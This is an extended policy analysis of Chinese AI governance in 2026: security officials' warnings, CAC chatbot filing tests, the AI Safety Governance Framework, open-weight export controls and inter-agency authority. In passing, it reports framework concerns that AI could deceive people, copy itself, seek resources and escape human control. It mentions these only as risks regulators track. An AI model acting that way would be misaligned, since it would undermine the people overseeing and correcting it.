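Political security comes first on the list, and *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (Le Grand Continent, 2026) treats political control as the Party's main worry about AI. Chen's essay supports this reading, but he also worries about specific technical dangers. He named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a change in cyberattacks. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) notes that Chen did not accuse anyone of using either model against China. Western governments had issued similar warnings a few months earlier.

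The fourth category, foreign technology controls, is a complaint about lost growth. Listing these controls as a security risk gives security officials a reason to support domestic chips and software, and Chen recommended more research on both. He also asked for closer coordination among departments, stronger security reviews, faster legislation and a platform for monitoring AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). He did not ask companies to slow down. In Cowhig's translation, he called innovation "the primary driving force" and security "the baseline requirement".

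Caixin's *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026) highlights how Chen links AI governance to the Five-Year Plan's instructions on national security. Chen's essay therefore continues existing policy, and it appeared in the same month that American AI executives were calling for slower development. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reported that Beijing warned about AI but rejected those calls. By late October China had also introduced new export controls on AI, although Concordia AI, which publishes the AI Safety in China newsletter, did not expect them to end the release of models that anyone can download.

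In November *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal, went further than Chen by publishing a warning that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion", and could threaten human survival. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that Sheehan considered this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. *Qiushi* did not call for a slowdown either, and some readers may take the warning as the journal's own opinion. The same language in a plenum decision or a State Council plan would be stronger evidence of a change in policy.

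### Does policy swing between control and growth?

China's AI policy texts seem to swing between development and safety. The government promoted growth in 2017, tightened control in 2021 and 2022, made concessions to industry in 2023, returned to safety in 2024 and set ambitious adoption targets in 2025. By 2026 the minister of state security was warning about AI in the main internet regulator's magazine.

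But this pattern comes partly from comparing different kinds of documents by different bodies. The State Council writes plans for growth, and the CAC writes rules on content. If they publish in alternate years, policy will seem to change direction even when neither body has changed its position. The 2023 measures are the best test because two versions of the same regulation can be compared. The final version favours development more than the April draft did, but that draft never took effect. Compared with the rules in force before 2023, the final measures added duties for companies and kept the earlier requirements on labelling and algorithms. If policy had swung towards development, existing controls should have loosened, and the main texts from 2017 to 2026 contain little sign of that.

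The second claim, which fits the evidence better, is that since 2024 China has placed firmer demands on companies and officials both to spread AI and to control it. The adoption targets and the higher cybersecurity fines came within months of each other. According to an official report covered in China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026), Chinese authorities have issued about 20 AI-related regulations since June 2025. The number of people using generative AI in China rose by 98 million in the first half of 2026, to more than 700 million. Zheng Ning, a law scholar quoted in the same article, says that policy once concentrated on technical breakthroughs and now also covers "how to use it and how to govern it".

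The figure of 20 regulations cannot show that rule-making has sped up without a count for an earlier period of the same length. Officials also spoke of guidelines from the education, commerce and health authorities on bringing AI into their sectors, and such guidelines may promote AI more than they restrain it. The higher fines and the court's opinion are firmer evidence because they change the legal consequences a company can face.

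Policies on AI development and safety have also become more demanding in different ways. Growth targets have percentages and dates, while the firmest safety rules cover content, data, network security and user protection. On loss of control, leaders have given stronger warnings and broad instructions to monitor and respond, but no law sets a level of danger at which a developer must stop. Local officials can be judged against the 70% adoption target, but there is no similar measure of how well they address frontier risks.

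### Is the Chinese debate about control and speed?

Lee (2026) describes these changes differently in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*. Lee works for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American organisation concerned with technological competition. Lee writes that Americans argue about safety and speed, meaning how fast companies should build more capable models when nobody can fully test or secure them, while the main Chinese argument is about control and speed. In Lee's account, the Party wants people and businesses to adopt AI quickly but fears that AI will weaken its hold over information, data and social order.

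Lee's best evidence is Chen's essay, especially Chen's decision to put political security first among the risks. Companies' behaviour also supports Lee's argument. A Chinese developer that lets forbidden political content through can immediately damage its business, which makes it harder to prioritise catastrophic risks that may be years away. Lee also finds little support for restraint in the Chinese military's published doctrine. In Lee's judgement, people in China who work on frontier risks have much less institutional power than the security and industrial bureaucracies.

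This explains the content rules and the adoption targets well. It also explains how officials can tighten control without slowing AI down, because most of their controls apply to what a model produces and how people use it. But Chen's essay supports Lee a little less than the list of risks suggests. Before he discusses political security, Chen describes AI as a strategic industry and an arena of competition between major powers. A minister whose job is control was therefore also arguing for faster AI development in the same essay, as Wu Dong of the CAC had done a year earlier. Lee recognises that the two camps overlap in practice, but these texts show that their public arguments overlap too.

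"Control" can also mean either the Party's control over how people use AI or people's control over what an AI system does. Lee asks which of these Xi means when he calls for "human control". The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) suggests that many in Beijing might not see a difference because the authorities could cut the power, shut down the internet and detain those responsible if an AI system went rogue. These measures depend on officials noticing the problem in time, and they would do little about copies of a Chinese model that people had downloaded and were running abroad.

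Evidence from 2026 makes it harder to treat loss of control as a minor theme in Chinese policy, though Lee does not claim that it is absent. Chen does not name it in any of his six headings. But the day after his essay appeared, the CAC released a new version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which is non-binding, and Martin reports that it identifies loss of control as a core risk.

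## What must Chinese AI developers do, and what is left voluntary?

Before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public, a company must satisfy the CAC that the model blocks forbidden content. The government also gives companies plenty of advice on the risk that a model could help someone attack a power grid or grow a dangerous virus, but it imposes few duties to address that risk. The export controls Beijing proposed in October 2026 are the main sign that this may be changing.

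### Taking a chatbot to the public

The 2023 interim measures require providers of services that can shape opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. Almost any general chatbot for the public counts as such a service.

Developers start by checking their training data against a national standard, whose final version took effect in November 2025. The figures here come from its 2024 texts. Before collecting text from a source, developers take a sample and drop the source if more than 5% of the sample is illegal or harmful. After collection, they read at least 4,000 items drawn at random from the whole dataset, and at least 96% must be acceptable. They also run keyword filters or classifiers over at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of that portion must pass.

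Next they put three sets of questions to the model.

| Question set | Minimum size | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Questions across all the listed content risks | 2,000 | At least 90% of sampled answers are acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | It refuses at least 95% of those sampled |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | It refuses no more than 5% of those sampled |

Developers cannot pass by making the model refuse every political question, because the last set requires it to discuss subjects such as China's political system, history and national heroes.

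The largest set covers 31 risks in five groups: violations of socialist core values, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, infringement of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical advice. None of the groups covers AI helping to make weapons or people losing control of AI. An early version of the standard included a warning to developers about AI that might deceive people, copy itself, or help with malware or biological or chemical weapons, but it included no tests for these risks.

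The pass marks would suit such risks badly anyway, because a model that gives working instructions for a weapon one time in ten has failed completely. By contrast, if a chatbot gives an unacceptable answer to one political question in ten, its provider can add filters and carry on.

The developer then sends the assessment report, the question sets, the list of blocked keywords and other documents to the provincial office of the CAC. Officials there test the model before they pass the file to Beijing. In law this is a filing (备案), which only puts something on record, but a company cannot launch its service without one, so it works much like a licence. According to the CAC's notices, 302 services had been filed by the end of 2024 and 611 by the start of November 2025. By then local offices had also registered 306 products through a lighter process for companies that build on a model somebody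 else has already filed.

Once the service is open, its provider must label what the model produces. Rules in force since September 2025 require a visible or audible notice on AI-made content that could mislead people, and a hidden label in the file's metadata. Social media platforms must check for the hidden label and tell users when they find one. A mandatory national standard sets the technical format for labels. The standard with the test questions is formally only recommended, but officials apply it when they review filings.

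The most immediate penalty is suspension of the service. Regulators have to use other laws to impose fines, some of which are severe. For instance, a company that seriously misuses personal data can be fined up to 50 million yuan or 5% of its yearly turnover.

### Duties beyond content security

Some binding rules go beyond what a chatbot may say. On 10 April 2026, the CAC and four other agencies issued rules on AI companions, products that maintain an emotional relationship with the user. AI Safety in China compared the final rules with the draft and found that the agencies had relaxed several duties. For example, the draft would have required a human to take over the conversation when a user seemed suicidal, while the final text requires providers to take "necessary intervention measures" and alert a guardian or emergency contact. Protections for children became stricter. Companies may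 not offer minors a virtual partner or relative, and users under 14 need a parent's consent.

These rules limit how a product behaves towards vulnerable people, and few of the changes have much to do with politics. As with the 2023 measures, regulators relaxed requirements that companies would have struggled to meet.

The ethics review measures, which MIIT and nine other institutions issued on 2 April 2026, apply earlier in a model's life cycle. Universities, research institutes and companies that work on AI must set up ethics committees to review projects before they go ahead. The draft required a committee only "where conditions permit", but the final version removed that qualification. An institution may hand the review to an outside service centre. Some high-risk projects need a second review by experts, and the same centre may not do both reviews.

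China's 2023 general rules on science ethics list the kinds of AI projects the authorities had in mind for a second review: highly autonomous decision systems used where health or safety is at stake, algorithms that can mobilise the public or steer opinion, and systems that strongly affect people's behaviour or emotions. A committee could place some frontier AI research in the first category. The 2023 generative AI measures exempt research altogether, so ethics review is the closest thing China has to a compulsory check before a model exists. The review is not yet demanding, because reviewers usually belong to the institution whose work they are reviewing, and much depends on standards for reviewers and risk assessment that CAICT and another standards institute still had to write.

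The AI clause in the amended Cybersecurity Law gives developers no new duties. The Supreme People's Court's opinion of September 2026 may matter more to them. It generally ties liability to fault, so judges have to decide what a careful developer would have done, and they could use voluntary official guidance to decide this.

### Why China has no general AI law

The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 both listed a draft AI law for submission to the national legislature. The 2025 plan omitted the draft law and referred more generally to legislation for the "healthy development" of AI.

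Under Chinese administrative law, a ministry cannot create a new licence by itself, and where no higher law exists it can normally set fines of no more than 100,000 yuan. That was the maximum fine in the CAC's April 2023 draft rules on generative AI. A rule requiring companies to get permission before training a very powerful model, with a penalty large enough to worry them, would therefore have to be based on a law or a State Council regulation.

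Legal scholars have continued to write drafts of an AI law. A group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published one in 2023 that would require permits for AI activities on a "negative list". Scholars around the China University of Political Science and Law published another in 2024 that would add extra duties for "critical AI". A third group, at Nanjing University, released an "AI Basic Law" on 9 April 2026. It is 13 pages long, while the others are about 30 pages each, because it is meant to set out principles and leave the details to later regulations. According to AI Safety in China, the lead author, Chen Kun, had earlier proposed four parallel laws: a basic law and separate ones on risk, innovation and the state's own use of AI.

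The Nanjing draft bans some uses, including terrorism and large-scale unlawful surveillance. It classifies systems as high-risk if they affect lives, property or basic rights, operate in fields such as courts, hospitals and banks, or have a capacity for mass dissemination or social mobilisation that might cause systemic harm. Most of these categories depend on where people use a system and how many people it reaches. A model with dangerous scientific knowledge would not clearly count as high-risk until someone used it in one of these ways.

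Two articles in state media that same month argued against a unified law. One said that "conditions are not ripe", and the other called a systematic law "not advisable". AI Safety in China summarises their objection as a concern about rigidity, since a detailed statute could soon be out of date. The concern is fair, because AI's main products have changed from chatbots to agents in about three years. But the Nanjing draft is designed to address it, and a short law could still give one ministry the power to set and update a danger threshold, so the objection is a better explanation for the lack of a long AI law than for the lack of any AI law.

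Another explanation is that the CAC can get much of what it wants without legislation. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* says that the government has become more cautious and that academic debates have limited influence on policy. It says the CAC has held back from new binding law and keeps its influence through TC260, which updates its AI Safety Governance Framework every year. The companion rules show that the CAC still writes binding rules when it is targeting a specific harm, but the account fits its approach to frontier risks well. Scholars have not given up, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported on further expert drafts in October 2026.

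### Three versions of the Framework

TC260 published the first version of the framework in September 2024. SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2025), an English copy from a European project that monitors Chinese standards, divides the risks into those inside AI systems and those that come from using them. Loss of control appears near the end of the second list, as a future ethical problem. TC260 could not rule out that AI might one day seek resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The list of real-world dangers includes the possibility that AI could help non-experts produce nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. TC260's main concern about open models was that flaws in a widely used model would spread to everything built on it.

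In September 2025, the second version of the Framework made loss of control much more prominent by adding "preventing loss of control" as a principle, along with the emergency controls described earlier. TC260 also explained the weapons risk more specifically, saying that models learn from very broad data and could pass dangerous knowledge to extremists. Sheehan and Singer highlighted the growing concern about people deliberately abusing open-source models, which is a separate problem from inherited flaws.

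The second version also introduced five levels of risk, from low to extremely serious. According to SESEC, the level depends on the setting in which people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it operates. Regulators could use the levels to ask more of some systems than of others, but a developer could not use them to work out which test result should stop a release.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) came out on 14 September. In the preface, TC260 describes AI as already showing signs of recursive self-improvement, and asks whether its speed and direction could exceed what humans can foresee and control. This is a considerable change from two years earlier, when TC260 treated loss of control as a distant possibility. The longest of the three appendices is about managing the risks of agents. TC260 also recommends regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can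 try out products under supervision.

The new version moves from describing the risks of open models to naming things that people should not do with them. State television, in an interview reprinted as 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), described these as red lines for downloading and using such models. Concordia AI reported that the regulator had flagged both loss of control and the risks of combining AI with biology a few days before the launch.

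Even so, version 3.0 opens with a general principle familiar from earlier policy. TC260 calls for giving development and security equal weight, with innovation as the "first task" (第一要务) and preventing risk as the "starting point and end point" (出发点和落脚点).

Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that the Framework is not compulsory but that regulators can measure companies against it. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), on the Xinhua news agency's website, reports that one of the CAC's technical centres helped write the Framework. Companies that depend on the CAC for their next filing therefore have good reason to read it.

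Guidance also turns into standards. After the agent warnings of early 2026, TC260 published a 90-page report identifying 11 threats to agents and proposing eight new standards, six of them for the next one or two years. Most of the report is about more immediate problems, such as leaked data and unauthorised tool use, but it also covers limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene. An earlier issue of AI Safety in China covered a standard on responding to AI emergencies.

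The Framework also has a foreign audience, which is a reason to read its strong language about loss of control with some caution. TC260 publishes it in Chinese and English, and Xinhua presents it as a way of carrying out the Global AI Governance Initiative, a diplomatic proposal. China Daily (2025) published the argument that version 2.0 brought China closer to international norms. Strong language in a document of this kind commits China to little. Whether TC260 writes standards with measurable tests for loss of control will be a better sign of intent.

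Wang Zhiwei, who heads a division at the CAC's data and technology centre, told state television that regular professional testing urgently needs to catch up in three areas: contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components, and the strength of a model's guardrails. His comments appear in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), on China National Radio's website. In the same report, a researcher from the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a three-layer assessment system in which companies test themselves, outside bodies verify the results, and regulators make spot checks.

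### What the companies have promised

In December 2024, 17 companies signed safety commitments through an industry alliance with close links to CAICT. They promised to set up teams to manage safety risks, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models and support research on frontier safety.

The Seoul commitments, which AI companies from several countries had signed seven months earlier, went further. The companies promised to define levels of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep it below those levels. Zhipu, the Chinese company now called Z.ai, also signed. The December pledge contains no such promise, so a company could fully comply with it and still release a model that it had found gives real help to a would-be terrorist.

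Several developers have since taken precautions that the published rules did not require. Concordia AI's newsletter covered a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 model in September 2026, a new safety department at ByteDance in October, and restrictions on offensive cyber use of the Kimi models. The companies could reverse these steps without breaking any rule, for example if a rival released a similar model with fewer limits.

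### Open models: encouraged, listed as a risk, and now controlled

The release of open-weight models is the clearest case of China's policy both encouraging a product and treating it with caution. A model's weights are the numbers set during its training. When a company publishes them, anyone can download the model, run it on their own computers and change it. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* notes that openness is a matter of degree, since a company can publish the weights but withhold its data or code.

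Chinese policy has favoured open release for several years, and the AI Plus plan includes support for open-source communities. Companies also have their own reasons to release models openly. According to Tech Policy Press, these include the kind of attention that helped DeepSeek, the search for investors and talent, and a shortage of advanced chips, which makes it hard to serve many users while training the next model. Free models also put pressure on American rivals' prices. The Jamestown Foundation, a research organisation in Washington, says open models also help to build a market for Chinese chips and spread Chinese technical standards to developing countries.

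Releasing a model's weights creates a safety problem because nobody can withdraw them once people have copied them. A provider can quickly fix a dangerous flaw in its own chatbot, but users who have downloaded the weights can keep the flawed version. They can also retrain a sound version to remove its safeguards. China's binding rules do little to address this because they apply to public services in China. DeepSeek must file its chatbot, but the CAC cannot regulate someone abroad who runs DeepSeek's weights on a private server.

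The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that developers counter that openness also helps defenders, because cybersecurity teams can inspect open models and adapt them. This argument is strong for software, where defenders can often repair the weaknesses they find. It is weaker for biology, because knowing how someone could make a pathogen does not quickly produce a vaccine.

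On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed legally binding controls in a draft revision of China's list of technologies whose export is banned or restricted. According to CSET, technologies in the first part of the list are banned from export outright, while those in the second part go through a review. The draft adds 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI.

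Some of the AI entries address serious misuse. Companies would be barred from exporting technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and would need permission to export technology for finding software weaknesses with AI. Other entries protect state secrets or industrial advantages. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the bans would also cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents used in defence or core government work.

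The effect on open models depends on how a Chinese company reaches foreign users. The Ministry of Commerce distinguished several cases in published answers to reporters.

| What the company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Lets foreigners use a restricted model through an app, website or programming interface | Not an export of the model's technology |
| Installs a restricted model for a customer abroad | An export that needs a licence |
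| Installs it on the company's own cloud abroad, with fairly low risk | An export that can get an automatic licence |
| Publishes AI technology as open source | An export that can get an automatic licence |
| Shares technology that is already public | Outside the controls |

The ministry says exports with an automatic licence can basically leave as soon as the company reports them. Presumably this helps only with restricted items, since banned items cannot be licensed.

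A company that installs a restricted model for one known customer faces a full review, yet it could publish the same model to everyone, including criminals, with little more than a form. This is a strange way to prevent misuse, but it makes more sense as industrial policy, because a private transfer may give a competitor valuable know-how, while open release wins users for Chinese technology. The ministry wrote that it wanted to encourage open source and also to keep AI under human control. Where those aims conflict, the draft mostly favours open source.

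Nevertheless, the government has a new means of control. Even an automatic licence requires a company to report what it is about to release, and officials could later move a type of model to the stricter procedure. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) interprets the draft as a demonstration that Beijing could stop the outflow, although it is not doing so. The Jamestown Foundation thinks the government may eventually adopt "tiered governance", with stricter treatment for riskier models.

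Until the final list appears, companies must already register with the Ministry of Commerce before they export any of the listed technologies. They must register when they transfer ownership, license a technology for use abroad or come under foreign control, and in other cases that the ministry may name. An open-source licence permits use abroad, so a cautious lawyer might advise a developer to register before uploading weights, but the ministry's answers do not settle whether this is required. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported on 22 October that the weights of Z.ai's model had become available while the proposal was pending, so the draft had not stopped such releases.

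### Do only the content duties bind?

China's filing system requires a company to prove that its chatbot avoids forbidden political material, but not that it would refuse to help design a virus. The common summary that content duties are binding and catastrophic-risk duties are not is accurate for this system, but it oversimplifies the law as a whole.

The binding duties cover AI companions and personal data as well as political content. Chinese law also punishes the people who would carry out a catastrophic attack. Making destructive computer programs is a crime, and the Biosecurity Law regulates work with dangerous pathogens. These laws may deter a user inside China, but they do little to make a developer find out in advance what its model can do, which is the main purpose of testing frontier models.

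The ethics measures are better counter-evidence because they bind developers and apply before a project begins. A strict committee could stop a dangerous experiment. It is hard to predict whether committees will do so, because each company chooses its own committee's members and the published rules give them no specific test for weapons or loss of control.

The export controls are the strongest counter-evidence. They place a legal ban on exporting a technology because of the damage it could do, and the Ministry of Commerce explicitly cites loss of control and misuse by "non-state actors" as reasons. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) puts more weight on competition with Washington, and the entries on chip design support that reading. Both motives can be genuine, and a company would have to obey the ban whichever was stronger. But the controls cover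 only what crosses the border, so a developer could train a model with the same abilities and use it inside China without breaking them. They do even less about biological weapons. The draft would ban exports of certain pathogen technologies, but it lists them under biomedicine, separately from the rules for AI models.

CAC officials who try out a model before accepting its filing can also ask it anything they choose, and a company that wants approval is unlikely to object to questions about explosives or malware. Some frontier testing may therefore happen privately. If so, developers cannot know the standard in advance, and outsiders cannot judge it.

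No published Chinese rule requires a developer to test whether a frontier model can help with biological weapons or shows signs of loss of control, to report the results to the government, or to withhold a model that does badly. The CAC could change part of this without waiting for an AI law by adding such tests to the standard it already applies to filings. The tests would then cover every new public chatbot in China, but not models that a company uses only internally or publishes for others to run.

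## Which government bodies share authority over AI?

The CAC decides whether a chatbot can open to the Chinese public, but it has much less say over a model's research, funding, computing power or export, which other ministries handle. Officially, every ministry pursues both development and safety, so the last column below shows only which goal its main duties mostly serve.

| Body | What it can order | What it can only recommend | Side its mandate favours |
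|---|---|---|---|
| CAC | Hold back a filing, suspend a public service, have a foreign service blocked | Measures in the AI Safety Governance Framework | Safety, above all content security |
| MIIT | Telecoms licences, and ethics reviews under the rules it leads | Most industry standards, and fixes for problems its testers find | Development |
| NDRC | Planning tasks for provinces, and terms for projects it approves | Safety rules that other ministries would have to write | Development |
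| Ministry of Science and Technology | Terms for research it funds | Ethical principles | Development |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Nothing to developers | Positions on global AI governance | Neither, since it presents both abroad |
| Ministry of Public Security | Network protection by companies, and criminal investigations | Precautions against new AI weaknesses | Safety |
| Ministry of State Security | Investigations of espionage and similar threats | Closer oversight by other departments | Safety, in the sense of state security |
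| The military | Work by its own forces and research projects | Military uses for civilian AI | Development, for military purposes |

### Regulators, planners and scientists

Zhuang Rongwen has led the CAC since 2018 and is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a guide to the officials behind the AI talks between China and the United States. His propaganda role helps explain why the CAC's tests began with political content. Sheehan finds that in the past two years or so the CAC has also taken on AI-enabled cyberattacks, psychological harm and the practical risks of agents. In May 2026, the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on agents. The Straits Times reports that the guidelines call for developers to get better at noticing and blocking improper behaviour, and list "operational loss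 of control" as a security risk.

MIIT's main job is to get AI into industry. After the Politburo's April 2025 session on AI, the ministry concentrated on carrying out the leadership's plans for self-reliance and industrial use, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Accelerates State-Led AI Mobilization Under Xi's 'New National System'*. But MIIT is better equipped for safety work than this mandate suggests, because CAICT and other bodies under it test and certify products, and it does much of the technical work behind the CAC's regulations.

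The NDRC influences AI through funding and planning. It leads the AI Plus programme and has long experience of building computing networks. In 2026 it joined the energy administration, MIIT and the data authority in sending every province the NDRC's *Action Plan for Promoting Two-Way Empowerment Between Artificial Intelligence and Energy*. Such orders can change how a data centre gets its electricity, but they do not set rules for what a model may do.

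The Ministry of Science and Technology advises the leadership on where AI is heading and pays for major national projects. People in China have told Sheehan that it is meant to be "the OSTP of China", after the White House's science policy office. The comparison is fair, since the ministry is an influential adviser but has little direct power over companies.

### Diplomats, security services and soldiers

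The Ministry of Foreign Affairs has its Department of Arms Control coordinate AI, which suggests that it sees AI partly as a strategic danger. Asia Society judges that the ministry lacks the rank, budget and technical capacity to direct the domestic agencies. The ministry also shares AI diplomacy with other bodies. The Ministry of Commerce announced that Chinese and American officials had held an AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of their trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). During Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for AI incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026).

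The Ministry of Public Security enforces a graded protection system that requires companies to secure their networks according to how much damage a breach would do. It also investigates crimes committed with AI. The Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service, helps test for cyber vulnerabilities, so at least one powerful security agency has some technical expertise of its own.

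The armed forces have a separate chain of command under the Central Military Commission. Since 2018, according to Asia Society, the commission's science and technology arm has run "rapid response groups" in cities such as Chongqing, Xi'an and Shenzhen to look for commercial advances the military could use. This work favours development, though military leaders have their own reasons to worry about control. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons.

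### Where the functions overlap

The agencies can be only partly sorted by function, because they often issue rules together. MIIT co-signs the CAC's AI regulations, including the rules on labelling AI-made content, although content is the CAC's field. The CAC co-signed MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, a plan for spreading AI through industry. It used its Party name, the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, for that plan, but issued the 2023 generative AI measures under its state name. The same officials can therefore act as a regulator of companies or as staff to a group of Party leaders.

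Several bodies also share authority over AI ethics. The Ministry of Science and Technology led the early push for ethics reviews, but MIIT, whose main job is industrial growth, took the lead on the final AI rules. CnTechPost's *China tightens AI oversight with new ethics review and service rules* (2026) describes the rules as an attempt to balance innovation with risk prevention. Geopolitechs lists ten bodies that worked on the draft with MIIT, including the health commission, the agriculture ministry and the central bank. These rules come closest to a veto over AI research. High-risk projects need an expert review led by the government, and reviewers have 30 days to decide and can reject a project, according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*.

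Even more bodies share authority over AI standards, including TC260. Xin Guobin, a vice minister of MIIT, announced in August 2026 that China had produced nearly 200 key AI standards, according to *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). The State Administration for Market Regulation has also helped lead 29 general standards, on subjects including security and trustworthiness, according to one of its officials cited in Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). Four agencies, including MIIT and the CAC, issued the 2024 guidelines for the AI industry's standards, according to a list by the law firm HSF Kramer.

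### Who settles a dispute

The leaders who oversee these agencies hold posts in different parts of the hierarchy. Cai Qi, who chairs the cyberspace commission, ranks fifth in the Party and also has a post on the Central National Security Commission. Ding Xuexiang, who ranks sixth, chairs the Central Science and Technology Commission and oversees the NDRC as executive vice premier. Vice Premier He Lifeng used to run the NDRC, and his protégé runs it now. He Lifeng also heads the office of the Party's financial and economic commission and leads trade talks with Washington. Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing oversees MIIT. The diplomats answer to the Central Foreign Affairs Commission.

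Chinese ministries of equal rank cannot normally give each other orders, so the agency in charge of a new rule asks the others for comments and negotiates the text until they agree to sign it. If they cannot agree, the dispute goes up to a vice premier, the premier or a Party commission, and finally to the Politburo Standing Committee, the seven leaders at the top of the Party.

In the earlier example, a CAC official wants to delay a model and an MIIT official wants to release it. The CAC official's line of command runs through Cai Qi, and the MIIT official's runs through Zhang Guoqing to Premier Li Qiang. Cai and Li both sit on the Standing Committee, under Xi. A commission with members from both sides might settle the dispute sooner, but on paper the first leaders with clear authority over both agencies are among the busiest people in China. Officials therefore have a strong incentive to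 compromise, or to leave a minor disagreement alone.

Sheehan reports that after ChatGPT appeared, the leadership apparently asked the NDRC to coordinate AI policy across the ministries, but never announced the role. He has heard that one of the NDRC's vice-chairs leads a working group for this purpose, but could not confirm it. The NDRC can presumably call the CAC and MIIT to a meeting, but there is no public evidence that it can overrule either of them on the safety of a model.

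### How influence has moved since 2023

*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) links changes in the leading agency to the leadership's confidence. From 2017 to early 2020, when Chinese leaders thought the country was catching up, the Ministry of Science and Technology led and the CAC was marginal. From 2020, when the economy was strong and leaders believed Chinese companies had largely caught up, the CAC became dominant. ChatGPT then exposed a gap with the United States during an economic slump, and the NDRC joined the CAC as a leading agency. The explanation fits the timing well. But the CAC kept its filing system and its powers over content when the NDRC rose, so these changes have mostly added leading agencies rather than replaced them.

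In the 2023 government reorganisation, the Ministry of Science and Technology gave up some of its peripheral work when it became a Party commission's office. A new National Data Administration, under the NDRC, took over part of data policy from the CAC. The CAC had concentrated on regulating data, while the new agency's task is to get companies to use and trade it. The new agency's first director came from the CAC, which Sheehan thinks may have been a political compromise. Asia Society reports that companies resisted early efforts to list the data they held. The push has continued, and China Daily's *New data group to boost digital economy, AI* (2026) reports that the government inaugurated a state data company in October 2026 to support AI.

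The NDRC's rise shows in the signatures on key AI regulations, where it has appeared second, behind the lead agency, since mid-2023. In July 2026 it also moved into diplomacy, when it and other departments issued an international plan for AI cooperation at the World AI Conference, according to Xinhua's *China issues action plan on AI cooperation, development* (2026). Most of the plan is about data, computing power and skills, but one of its eight parts proposes that countries share information on cyber threats and work together to prevent the misuse of AI, according to the text published by the financial outlet Yicai.

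The strongest evidence that the NDRC wants a role in safety comes from its press conference on 3 November 2026. Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of its innovation department, said the government would speed up a "foundational, comprehensive" AI law and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. He promised more coordination among departments and NDRC support for regulatory sandboxes. He also said companies should disclose safety risks promptly and report incidents and vulnerabilities, according to National Business Daily's *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险？* (2026). Sina Finance reported that Wang said several AI safety incidents had occurred around the world during the year and called for countries to warn each other of vulnerabilities.

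Wang's statement on the law went a little further than earlier ones because he spoke of speeding up the legislation itself. Caixin reports that the justice minister, He Rong, had promised in the spring to speed up research on AI legislation, and a foreign ministry official used similar words at the United Nations in August. A national law could give some agency the licensing power that no ministry can create alone. But Wang did not name a drafting body or a date, and the press conference was about new sources of growth. Asia Society still describes the NDRC's AI work as mainly data centres and industrial policy. The NDRC has become important to any future safety system but does not yet have much expertise in frontier risks.

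The CAC has extended its influence through technical committees. Geopolitechs reports that CNCERT, the national computer emergency response centre, organised the drafting of the second AI Safety Governance Framework under CAC guidance. TC260 has since set up an AI safety working group, WG9, which Sheehan expects to become central to how China deals with frontier risks. Agencies probably bargain less over a technical document than over a regulation that six or seven of them sign, and the CAC can still apply parts of the document when assessing filings.

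### A model that could help design a pathogen

If testers found that a new Chinese model could help people with limited training design a dangerous virus, at least a dozen government bodies would have some claim to be involved.

| Body | Its claim | What it could do about the release |
|---|---|---|
| CAC | Regulates public AI services | Hold back the filing, or suspend the chatbot |
| MIIT | Oversees the industry, the ethics rules and CAICT | Press the company to wait |
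| NDRC | Coordinates AI policy | Bring the agencies together |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Guides and funds research | Withhold funds, and help decide which exports to restrict |
| National Health Commission | Regulates laboratories that handle human pathogens | Control the laboratories, but not the model |
| Ministry of Agriculture and Rural Affairs | Handles animal and plant diseases | The same |
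| Ministry of Commerce | Controls exports | Demand a licence, if the technology is on its list |
| Ministry of Public Security | Investigates crime and protects networks | Act against people who misuse the model |
| Ministry of State Security | Protects state security | Investigate, and warn the leadership |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Deals with worried foreign governments | Pass on information |
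| The military | Prepares for biological attack | Advise the Central Military Commission |
| Central National Security Commission | Makes national decisions on biosecurity | Direct the others |

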